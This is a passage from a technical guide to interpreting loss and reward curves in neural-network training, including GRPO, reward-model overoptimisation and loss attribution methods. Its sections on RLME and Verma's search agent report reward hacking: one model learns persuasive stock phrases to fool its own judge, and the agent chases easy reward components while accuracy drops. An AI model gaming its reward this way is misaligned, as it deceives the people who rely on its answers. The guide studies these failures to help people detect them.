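| One expert per language | 2 | 1 |
| Half of each text to each expert, at random | 1 | 1 |

The term gives specialisation the maximum penalty and favours random routing when it is computed for each text, but it has the same value for both when it is computed over the batch. Falke and colleagues point out that many training programs compute it over the tokens on one processor, which in large runs may hold only one text.

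To measure specialisation directly, they trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. For each expert, they calculated the share of its tokens that came from its most common language, then averaged these shares over all experts. They call this average routing purity. It counts only tokens that clearly belong to a language, which excludes digits and punctuation. For comparison, they built a router that sends these tokens to a fixed group of experts for each language. This router reached a lower held-out loss than any router that had to learn the assignment.

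One study compared 98 set-ups that differed in the balancing method, its strength and the number of texts it covered. Set-ups that balanced over a single text could achieve even use of the experts or specialisation, but not both. Balancing over more texts eased this conflict, and the choice of method made little difference. On the eight-language data, held-out loss closely followed how well a set-up combined even use with specialisation.

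Falke and colleagues then trained the same 98 set-ups on Dolma3, an ordinary mix of training text. There, the held-out loss no longer tracked the combination of even use and specialisation, so a team that tuned its router on small models with ordinary data could have missed that the balancing scope matters. Its effect became visible in models 35 times larger, trained on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma3. Balancing over 4, 16 or 64 texts used the experts almost equally evenly, at about 96% of the maximum, but the held-out loss was lower with more texts. The improvement was largest on specialised material such as scientific papers and mathematics. This fits the idea that the experts had specialised more, although ordinary text lacks the language labels needed to measure purity in the same way.

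A program may also limit how many tokens one expert can take from each processor and skip the expert computation for any excess tokens. Under a strict limit, wide balancing lost its advantage, and strong balancing over single texts gave the lowest loss. The number of skipped tokens is therefore worth logging alongside the balancing term.

### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network learns the solution of an equation, such as the temperature along a heated bar. It takes a position as input and outputs the solution's value there. One loss term is the average squared residual, where the residual is how far the output is from satisfying the equation at a sample point. Another term measures how far the output is from the known starting or boundary values.

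Both terms can be tiny when the solution is badly wrong. Take the equation $u'(x) = 10u(x) - 10$ with the starting value $u(0) = 1$. The correct solution is $u = 1$ everywhere. Suppose that a network has learned

$$u(x) = 1 + 0.0001\left(e^{10x} - 1\right)$$

The network's starting value is exact, and its residual is 0.001 at every point, so the equation term of the loss is one millionth. But at $x = 1$, the network outputs 3.2 instead of 1.

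The equation amplifies small errors by a factor of about 22,000 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. If the signs on the right-hand side are reversed, giving $u'(x) = 10 - 10u(x)$, errors shrink as $x$ increases. The correct solution is still $u = 1$, but the same residual of 0.001 would leave an error of at most 0.0001. The two networks would have identical loss terms, so the residual is a poor guide to the error unless you know how strongly the equation amplifies errors.

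A network can also satisfy the equation at the sample points and violate it in between. Computing the residual at new points exposes this failure, but not the one in the example above, where the residual is 0.001 everywhere. Comparing the network with a conventional numerical solution at a few points would catch both.

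## Reading reinforcement-learning runs

In nearly every run described so far, the training data existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own data by making attempts, each of which receives a score. The program still prints a loss, but a lower loss no longer means a better network.

Researchers call the network in such a run a policy. Given a situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The return is the sum of the rewards in one attempt, so it equals the reward when a language model gets a single score for its whole answer. The advantage of an action is the return expected after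 it, minus the policy's average return from the same situation. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.7 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.3.

### Why the loss does not track performance

Training should raise the average return, $J = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the attempt $y$ and $R(y)$ is its return. Because the gradient of $\ln \pi$ is $\nabla\pi / \pi$,

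$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y)$$

The last sum is an average over the policy's own attempts, so a program can estimate it from a sample of $N$ of them. Training software expects a loss to lower, so the program gives it

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(y_i) \ln \pi(y_i)$$

The gradient of $L$ at the current weights is an estimate of $-\nabla J$. The loss $L$ is defined only to supply that gradient, and its value has no useful meaning.

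If a policy chooses between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0, and picks the first with probability $p$, its average return is $p$ and its average loss is $-p \ln p$. As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.37, the average return almost quadruples, but the loss also rises, from 0.23 to 0.37. At $p = 0.9$, the loss has fallen to 0.09. Adding 9 to both rewards would raise the loss at $p = 0.5$ from 0.35 to 6.6 without changing the average gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1. For the same reason, programs can replace the return with the advantage, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

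OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial on reinforcement learning, describes two ways the loss differs from an ordinary one. The data come from the current policy, so they change whenever the weights do. The loss also has the right gradient only at the weights that generated the data, so after one update, lowering it further on the same batch usually makes the policy much worse. For example, if an action has a negative advantage, the loss falls without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. The lost probability can go to any other action, much as it could go to any other answer when DPO makes a rejected answer less likely. OpenAI advises watching only the average return.

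Some methods also train a second network to predict the return, and use its predictions to calculate advantages. Its squared error is an ordinary loss, but the returns it is trained to predict change as the policy changes. If the policy suddenly starts to succeed, the old predictions become wrong, so this loss can rise because the policy has improved.

### Why the GRPO loss is zero

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train language models on problems with answers that a program can check. It needs no second network, because it samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with each other. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for this method in the company's TRL library, defines the advantage of answer $i$ from its reward $r_i$ and the rewards $\mathbf{r}$ of its group:

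$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

The loss for a group of $G$ answers, with $|o_i|$ tokens in answer $i$, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \left( \rho_{i,t} A_i - \beta k_{i,t} \right)$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the answer. The term $k_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ is its coefficient.

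If the program makes only one update per batch, the weights in the numerator and the denominator are the same, and every ratio is exactly 1. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0 and four answers of equal length have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{4}(1 + 1 - 1 - 1) = 0$$

The gradient isn't zero, because the program treats the denominator of the ratio as a constant. To see this, let the policy have a single weight $\theta$, and let its probability of a correct answer be $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ this is 0.5. A slight increase in $\theta$ raises the log-probability of a correct answer at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of a wrong answer at the same rate. The gradient of the loss is therefore

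$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\left(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5\right) = -0.5$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises $\theta$ to 0.05 and the probability of a correct answer to 0.5125. The next batch contains new answers, so the ratios start at 1 again and the logged loss is zero again. Accuracy can rise from 30% to 90% this way while the logged loss stays at zero.

Several settings break this cancellation. If the program makes a second update on the same batch, the ratios in the example are 1.025 for correct answers and 0.975 for wrong ones, and the loss is −0.025. Unequal answer lengths can also make the loss nonzero, depending on how the program averages. The table applies four formulas from the TRL manual to the same rewards, with all ratios at 1.

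| Loss formula | All answers 100 tokens | Correct answers 100 tokens, wrong answers 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO: average within each answer, then over answers | 0 | 0 |
| DAPO: average over all tokens | 0 | 0.50 |
| Dr. GRPO: sum over tokens, divided by the number of answers times a maximum length of 1,000 | 0 | 0.10 |
| SAPO: different weighting for positive and negative advantages | −0.05 | −0.05 |

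The loss under DAPO or Dr. GRPO is positive when answers with negative advantages are longer, and negative when the correct answers are longer. The SAPO value comes entirely from two default settings. None of these numbers measures how often the model is right.

The terms can also fail to cancel exactly when TRL generates answers with vLLM, a separate program built for speed. vLLM's token probabilities differ slightly from the training program's, and TRL by default weights the tokens to correct for this, which changes the sum. Hugging Face warns that the mismatch biases the gradient and can make training unstable. Other methods multiply the advantage by the answer's log-probability instead of the ratio. The gradient at the model's current weights is the same, but if the correct answers have a log-probability of −50 and the wrong ones −60, the loss is −5 instead of 0.

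With a KL penalty, the GRPO loss usually rises during successful training. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the KL divergence starts at zero and can only go up as the model changes. A user's log in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* shows a tiny rise of this kind, with the loss displayed as 0.0 during the run and 0.0000217 at the end. Another user multiplied the final KL divergence, 0.00055, by the penalty weight, 0.04, and got 0.000022, which nearly matches the final loss. The gradient's size stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, so the weights were changing throughout. TRL now sets the penalty weight to 0 by default, so many current logs lack even this small rise.

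### When zero means that nothing is happening

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the loss and the gradient are zero too. The loss is the same as in the example with two right and two wrong answers, but here the model learns nothing from the group.

Unanimous groups become more common as a model improves. If it solves a prompt with probability $p$ and gives $G$ answers, the chance that all of them get the same score is

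$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Some reinforcement-learning methods score each answer against other answers to the same prompt, so a prompt gives no reward signal when all its answers are right or all are wrong. If the model samples eight answers independently, each with probability $p$ of being right, the chance of this is 66% at $p = 0.05$, under 1% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 92% at $p = 0.99$. A flat reward curve may therefore mean that the prompts have become too easy or were always too hard, rather than that the model has reached its limit.

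Zero reward on many steps can mean that a model is learning nothing, or that it is learning only from the other steps. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), one practitioner's record of runs on small hardware budgets, describes both cases. In an early run, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model never solved the task, so there were no successes to reinforce. In a later run, a model with 32 billion weights, training on hard competition mathematics, had zero reward and zero loss on 70% of its steps. Verma nearly stopped that run, but the model was learning steadily from the steps where some answers were right. The share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, split into all right and all wrong, distinguishes these cases. It also shows whether to look for harder prompts, if most of those groups are all right, or easier ones,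 if most are all wrong.

### Other curves worth logging

Logging each reward component separately is as important as logging the terms of a loss. If a program gives points for both a correct answer and the required format, the total can rise because the model has learned only the format. Verma describes this pattern, with the format reward at its maximum and accuracy at zero. The curves can look the same if the code that extracts the answer expects a different format from the one the model uses, so it's worth scoring a few answers by hand.

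Answer length can reveal faults in the training setup. In Verma's first attempt at a small arithmetic puzzle, the program cut off every answer at 256 tokens, before the model had finished. With a limit of 1,024, it cut off only about 3% of answers, and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3. If answers get longer but not more accurate, the cause may be how the loss is averaged over tokens. The original GRPO formula divides each answer's loss by its length, so each token in a wrong 300-token answer gets a third of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer. A model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer.

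Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's next token is, averaged over its answers. When it falls close to zero, the answers to a prompt become nearly identical, as do their rewards, and the learning signal disappears. In the collapses Verma describes, entropy typically fell from about 0.4 to below 0.05 between steps 20 and 50, before the text visibly got worse. Verma suggests intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for ten steps. These numbers come from one person's models and tasks, so another team would need to find the normal range for its own.

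The KL divergence from the starting model shows how far the policy has moved. A sudden jump can mean that training has become unstable or that the policy has found an odd kind of answer that scores well. TRL logs the divergence only when the penalty weight isn't zero, so a team using the default of zero has to keep a copy of the starting model and compute it on a sample of answers.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

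The average reward measures how well the policy's outputs score under whatever calculates the reward. This may be a program that checks the final answer, but it's often a reward model, which is another network trained to predict human judgments. The policy can then raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

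They fitted formulas to the gold score $R$ in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, and for the simpler method of generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-$n$), these are

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' d)$$

The constants depend on the reward model and the amount of data, and $\beta$ here isn't the penalty weight in GRPO. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha'/(2\beta')$ and the reinforcement-learning score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The best-of-$n$ score returns to its starting level at twice the peak's distance, which is four times its KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning score does so at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

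KL divergence could therefore serve as a warning signal, but only after someone has measured where the gold score peaks. The peak came at almost the same KL divergence for language models of two sizes, so a smaller model might help set the limit for a larger one. A limit from best-of-$n$ sampling wouldn't work for reinforcement learning, which used far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Adding a KL penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, as stopping the run earlier would have done, though Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings.

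They also suspected that reward models with equal held-out loss would withstand this pressure equally well, whatever their sizes and amounts of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, with $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

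$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

Increasing the data from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\ln M$ from 10.3 to 12.6, so the best possible gain rises by only about 11% if nothing else affects it. With a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. However, the experiments used best-of-$n$ and a related reweighting method, so the KL limits may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which used KL divergence very differently in the earlier study.

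### A model that learned to convince its own judge

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried to train a model on mathematics without giving it the right answers. After the model answered a problem, they asked it "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. They call this method RLME. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights, on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from the Marin example.

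RLME at first raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of a model rewarded for matching the true answers, and the result held over six trials. When training continued long after accuracy had stopped improving, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The model had begun to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

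Replacing the single judge with a panel of four models smoothed the reward curve but didn't prevent the collapse, apparently because the same tricks worked on most of the judges. A smooth reward curve is therefore not evidence that the reward is sound.

Showing the judge the true answer for a small fraction of the prompts did work. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts think that these examples anchor what the judge treats as correct. The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few were enough. In an invented example, a judge that can't see the true answer gives an honest solution a "Yes" probability of 0.95 and a bluff 0.99, so bluffing gains 0.04 per prompt. A judge that can see the true answer gives the honest solution 0.99 and the bluff 0.001, so bluffing loses 6.9. If the judge sees the true answer on 1% of prompts,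 bluffing loses 0.07 and gains 0.04, averaged over all prompts. If the reward were the probability itself, the loss would be only 0.01, and bluffing would still increase the average reward.

Rentschler and Roberts mention a fall in accuracy as a warning of the collapse, and note that stopping training at that point avoids it. Measuring accuracy requires some problems with known answers, even if the method itself doesn't need them. Reading a sample of the model's answers would also have exposed the stock phrases.

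### A search agent that collected the easy points

Verma trained a model with 4 billion weights to answer questions by searching for information. The reward was a weighted sum of five components. The model earned points for overlap with the correct answer (the F1 score) and for basing its answer on the passages it found. It lost points for searching too many times, repeating searches and making malformed requests.

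At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the correct ones. By step 1,000 this had fallen to about 19.9%, while the training reward had climbed to about 0.50. The agent was making about one search per question and scored about 88% for basing its answers on the passages. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but it was already present at step 1,000. A more obvious breakdown came at step 1,302, when answers became so long that the program cut them off. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent another breakdown at step 1,416.

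According to Verma, the training score looked healthy throughout, and only held-out accuracy showed the decline. Answer length jumped too late to serve as a warning. A separate curve for the F1 component might have shown the problem earlier, and Verma now recommends logging every component.

In an invented example, one answer gets 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for behaviour, another gets 0.2 and 0.3, and a plain sum gives both 0.5. Verma's solution was to make the behaviour points depend on correctness:

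$$R = F_1 + F_1\, \sigma(F_1) \times (\text{behaviour points})$$

$\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The two answers now score 0.42 and 0.23, and a completely wrong answer gets no credit for good behaviour. When Verma removed this dependence on correctness in a later test, the run did not collapse, but it did worse.

The size of the fall in accuracy is less certain than its direction. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint from a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't been able to explain that 7.7-point gap, which is larger than the 6.9-point fall. If the readings at steps 500 and 1,000 came from different evaluation set-ups, the set-ups alone could explain the fall. The later breakdown, and its return after the length limit had doubled, are better evidence that something was wrong with the run.

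A held-out test also needs enough questions to detect such a fall. When accuracy is near 25%, the difference between two independent measurements has a margin of error of about ±20 points with 36 questions, the number in Verma's early tests, and about ±5 points with 500. Using the same questions for every checkpoint would usually reduce that margin, just as using the same text does when comparing losses.

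## Splitting the loss by example, token and parameter

Cross-entropy is an average over millions of tokens, so researchers can average over a chosen few thousand instead, even though it has no separate components like those in the reward of Verma's search agent.

Suppose that partway through training, a network learns to match closing brackets to opening ones. This affects one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens falls from 2.5 nats to 0.5. The average loss over all tokens then falls by only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats. This is about a quarter of the noise floor Kim and colleagues measured, 0.0082, so two runs of the same recipe usually differ by more. Someone with only the average losses would need about 264 runs of each of two recipes to show that only one teaches this skill.

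The change is obvious when the loss is averaged over only the bracket tokens. A held-out set of 4 million tokens contains about 4,000 bracket tokens. If their individual losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error of their average is $3/\sqrt{4000} \approx 0.05$ nats, much smaller than the drop of 2 nats.

The average can hide harm just as easily. If the network later forgot the skill, a 0.002 drop in loss on the other tokens would keep the curve level.

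### How sudden gains make a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve could mean that the network gets gradually better at everything. It could also be the sum of many sudden improvements that happen at different times. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on the second possibility. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate units, such as a fact or a simple algorithm, which a network has either learned or not. They call these units quanta. The network learns the most useful ones first, and the $k$-th quantum helps on a fraction $p_k$ of tokens, proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If learning a quantum lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the tokens that need it, a network with the first $n$ quanta has the loss

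$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The sum runs over the quanta that the network still lacks. Each one disappears from it all at once, yet the total follows a smooth power law, because no single quantum contributes much.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to say whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones, and some tasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each task stayed on a plateau and then dropped, but the drops came at different times and the average loss fell smoothly.

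Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging over tasks smooths the loss curve. With 64 similar tasks, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall on one task. They also built tasks with two parts, one private to each task and one shared by all of them. The answer was 0 if both parts were 1, and 1 otherwise. One task's loss dropped to half a bit, stayed there, and later dropped again. One would expect a loss of half a bit from a network that has learned only the private part. When that part is 0, the answer is certain and the loss is zero. When it is 1, the answer depends entirely on the shared part and the loss is one bit. Both cases are equally common, so the average is half a bit. A plateau in the loss of a narrow group can therefore show which part of a skill is missing, if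 one knows how the task is built.

The order in which a network learns skills depends on their difficulty as well as their frequency. Minniti and colleagues estimate that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency. When they made the composite tasks only slightly more common than the simpler ones they build on, the networks learned the simpler ones first. When the composite tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them first, apparently by learning them directly.

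To test whether language models learn this way, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on each of about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size. On most, it improved at several sizes, which the theory can explain only by assuming that these tokens depend on several quanta. Because each size had only one run, they warn that some sharp drops could be noise between seeds. The 45 additional Pythia runs described earlier could be used to test this for the smaller models. Michaud and colleagues also concede that a gradual process might explain the data more simply.

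The average loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. If the theory is right and the number of quanta a network learns is proportional to its number of weights, a network twice as large learns twice as many quanta, but its reducible loss is only 5.6% lower. The theory is less accurate for training time, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of steps.

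Even on a single task, the loss can drop suddenly after gradual learning. In the algorithmic tasks of *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up internal features that had little effect on the loss, then abruptly mastered the whole task. Detecting such features requires measurements inside the network, such as the restricted and excluded losses in the next section.

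### A bump that led to a mechanism

The best-known example of a grouping that revealed a mechanism sorts tokens only by their position in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) investigated a small bump in the loss early in the training of language models. The bump appeared at every model size, as long as the model had more than one layer.

A bump in the total loss could have many causes. To narrow them down, Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th and averaged the difference over many texts. This score stays the same when a network improves equally at all positions, and changes only when the network gets better or worse at using the extra 450 tokens of context. The score fell sharply during the bump, as the models gained most of their ability to use context in that short period.

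At the same time, the models developed induction heads. Attention heads are units in a layer that move information between tokens, and an induction head works with a head in an earlier layer to continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again. The earlier head has marked each token with information about the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Dr". At the second "Dr", the induction head detects that mark and raises the probability of "Okafor". Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by giving the models a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so only copying can lower the loss.

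Many things change early in training, so the timing alone would be weak evidence. Olsson and colleagues also changed the network's design in ways that affected whether and when induction heads could form, and the improvement in the score changed correspondingly. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced the models' use of context. The evidence that induction heads account for most of this use of context is strong in small attention-only models but, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, only correlational in large models.

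*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) supports the link using an artificial task. A network had to choose the right label from two that appeared in its context, out of five possible labels overall. It first learned to guess between the two, which corresponds to a fall in loss from $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Then the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output barely affected the finished network, whose accuracy stayed at 99.98%. But those heads had helped to lower the loss through that path earlier in training, so a test on the finished network alone would have missed this contribution.

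### Dividing the loss among the weights

Olsson and colleagues had a candidate mechanism from their earlier study of small models. Without a candidate, one can start from the weights and ask which of them lowered the loss. In 2019, Lan and colleagues proposed a method for this, Loss Change Allocation (LCA). It rests on an identity from calculus. If $C$ is the path that the weights take from their initial values $\theta_0$ to their final values $\theta_T$, then

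$$L(\theta_T) - L(\theta_0) = \int_C \nabla L(\theta) \cdot d\theta$$

The dot product has one term per weight, so it divides the change in loss among the weights. Over a very small step, a weight's share is its gradient times the change in its value. Suppose one weight has a gradient of −0.5 and moves by 0.02, while another has a gradient of 0.3 and moves by 0.01. The first contributes −0.01 and the second +0.003, so together they lower the loss by 0.007. A weight can move in a direction that raises the training loss because each update is based on one batch, whereas LCA uses the gradient on the whole training set.

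Real training steps are too large for this simple product to be accurate. In Lan and colleagues' tests, it overestimated the total fall in loss by 75% to more than 4,000%. They therefore averaged the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, giving the middle four times the weight of each of the others, and divided the step further where necessary. This brought the total error below 1%.

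"LCA: Loss Change Allocation for Neural Network Training" splits the change in training loss at each step among the network's individual weights. In small image classifiers, only 50% to 58% of the weights helped reduce the loss at a typical step, and each weight helped about half of the time. The loss still fell because the helpful contributions slightly outweighed the harmful ones.

A layer's share of the loss change does not reliably predict the effect of freezing that layer. In a 20-layer ResNet, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss over the whole run, across ten runs. Freezing the last layer at its random initial weights improved the final loss, which confirms that the changes to its weights had been harmful. Freezing the first layer brought no benefit, because neighbouring layers then helped less.

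Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates came too late. The optimiser used momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each update, and at the usual setting the gradient information was on average nine steps old. When they shortened this delay for the last layer alone, the layer began to lower the loss, and it did so more as the delay got shorter, but neighbouring layers began to raise the loss instead. Not every network had layers that raised the loss, and these experiments didn't include language models.

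### From single weights to shared directions

LCA is limited as a way to find skills because it assigns changes in loss to individual weights, while a skill probably depends on many weights at once, and because it measures the loss over all examples together. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses both limitations with POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). POLCA divides the change in each token's loss among directions in weight space, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights.

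1. **Choosing the directions.** At regular checkpoints, the program finds the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, at right angles to all the directions it has already chosen. In the river valley described earlier, many of these would run from one hillside to the other, and movement along them would be mere bouncing. The program therefore drops every direction along which the average loss didn't fall over the run.
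2. **Assigning the changes.** For token $x$ and direction $b$, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

$$\left(b \cdot \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\right)\left(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\right)$$

The first factor measures how the token's loss changes as the weights move along $b$, and the second measures how far they moved in that direction. A small correction accounts for curvature. Adding up these changes gives each token a separate loss curve for every direction.

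3. **Clustering.** For each direction, the program leaves out tokens whose curve rose, then groups tokens with similar curves. A token can belong to different groups in different directions, so the method can handle tokens that depend on several skills.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task with known skills. They trained a network with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers and examined 5,000 digits of its answers. The skills included adding the digits in a given place and carrying a 1 from the place before.

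Clustering the ordinary loss curves of the individual digits separated them by place but not by whether they involved a carry. No cluster had more than 51% carries, which is hardly better than chance, since with random digits a carry reaches the tens place 45% of the time and the hundreds place 49.5% of the time. With POLCA, one cluster had 97% carries.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters that bend most after step 1,000 |
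|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each digit | 51.4% | 0% |
| LCA, for 50 large weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| POLCA, standard directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

In the table, random directions separated the carries nearly as well as directions based on curvature, although the best cluster captured 66% of all carries instead of 74%. Finding changes late in training, when the average loss was already flat, did require directions based on curvature. The last column is weak evidence that these late changes were sudden, because Kangaslahti and colleagues date a change by the point where a curve bends most, and even a gently bending curve has such a point.

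The 97% is also the best result among the clusters from 50 directions. The team used the correct labels to pick it, and had tuned the clustering on this task. The comparison with LCA is fairer than the one with ordinary loss, because LCA's best result was also chosen from 50 sets of curves. POLCA's second- and third-best clusters, with 95% and 90% carries, were also better than LCA's best.

The team then trained a model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained cases where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the curve for noun phrases that rename the noun before them roughly mirrored the curve for similar phrases in lists.

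Here there were no correct labels to check the clusters against. The program described each cluster by the parts of speech that covered at least 70% of its tokens, and the team refined the description by hand after reading the ten most typical examples. Running the same procedure on random groups of tokens would show how often it produces a neat description by chance. A stronger test would undo the network's movement along one direction and check whether the loss rises only on tokens in the matching cluster. POLCA also needs many closely spaced checkpoints, which takes a lot of computing resources for large models.

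### Gains that cancel

The mirror-image clusters are an example of one group of tokens improving while another gets worse. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, argue that this kind of cancellation slows the training of language models in general. They trained models with 14 to 472 million weights and plotted loss against steps with logarithmic scales on both axes. Each curve looked like two straight lines, a steep one followed by a much flatter one. They call the change between them loss deceleration. After the break, the loss at step $T$ is approximately

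$$L_T \approx L_d \left(\frac{t_d}{T}\right)^{r_d}$$

where the break happens at step $t_d$ and loss $L_d$, and $r_d$ is the slope of the flatter line. The smallest model broke at step 5,900 with a loss of 4.05, and its slope was then 0.013. The formula gives 3.86 at the end of the run, and the measured loss was 3.88.

| Weights | Loss at the break | Fall in loss per doubling of steps, before | Fall in loss per doubling of steps, after | Final loss |
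|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 11% | 0.9% | 3.88 |
| 78 million | 3.38 | 14% | 1.4% | 3.15 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 15% | 2.4% | 2.80 |

The fit treats the irreducible loss as zero. A curve that approaches a positive floor also flattens on such a plot, so the bend alone doesn't prove that anything changed in how the network learns. The changes on individual tokens are better evidence. Mircea and colleagues write $\Delta\ell_i$ for the change in the loss on token $i$ between two checkpoints, and measure cancellation by

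$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}$$

$D$ is 0 if all tokens change in the same direction and 1 if gains and losses cancel completely. If one token improves by 0.5 and another gets worse by 0.4, the net change is 0.1 out of a total movement of 0.9, so $D$ is 0.89. With $M$ as the average size of the changes, the change in the average loss is exactly

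$$|\Delta L| = M(1-D)$$

This equation separates two reasons for slow progress. The losses on individual tokens may be changing less, or the changes may be cancelling more. Around the break, $M$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which slows progress by a factor of 1.5, while $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which slows it by a factor of 10. Mircea and colleagues call this state zero-sum learning and trace it to gradients that point in opposite directions for different tokens. They also found that the curvature of the loss fell around the break, which counts against the alternative explanation that the steps had become too large for an increasingly curved loss.

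Larger models had less cancellation after the break, even though their gradients at each weight opposed each other slightly more on average. But they had more weights where the opposition was weak, which may leave more ways to improve many tokens together. However, much of their advantage in loss appeared long before the break. At step 32, the model with 37 million weights already had a loss 0.76 lower than the one with 14 million, and the gap later shrank to about 0.45.

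Zero-sum learning fits poorly with the simplest form of the quantization theory. If a network learned one skill and left everything else alone, the tokens that need the skill would improve, the others would stay the same, and $D$ would be 0. The two ideas are still compatible if some tokens make lasting gains while the loss on others rises and falls a lot. $D$ doesn't distinguish a real conflict between tokens from temporary fluctuation, and it gets smaller when the two checkpoints are further apart. The main runs kept the learning rate constant, so some of the cancellation may come from the weights bouncing between hillsides. Computing $D$ between decayed copies of the checkpoints, like those in the test for a flat curve, would help check this.

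### Choosing the groups

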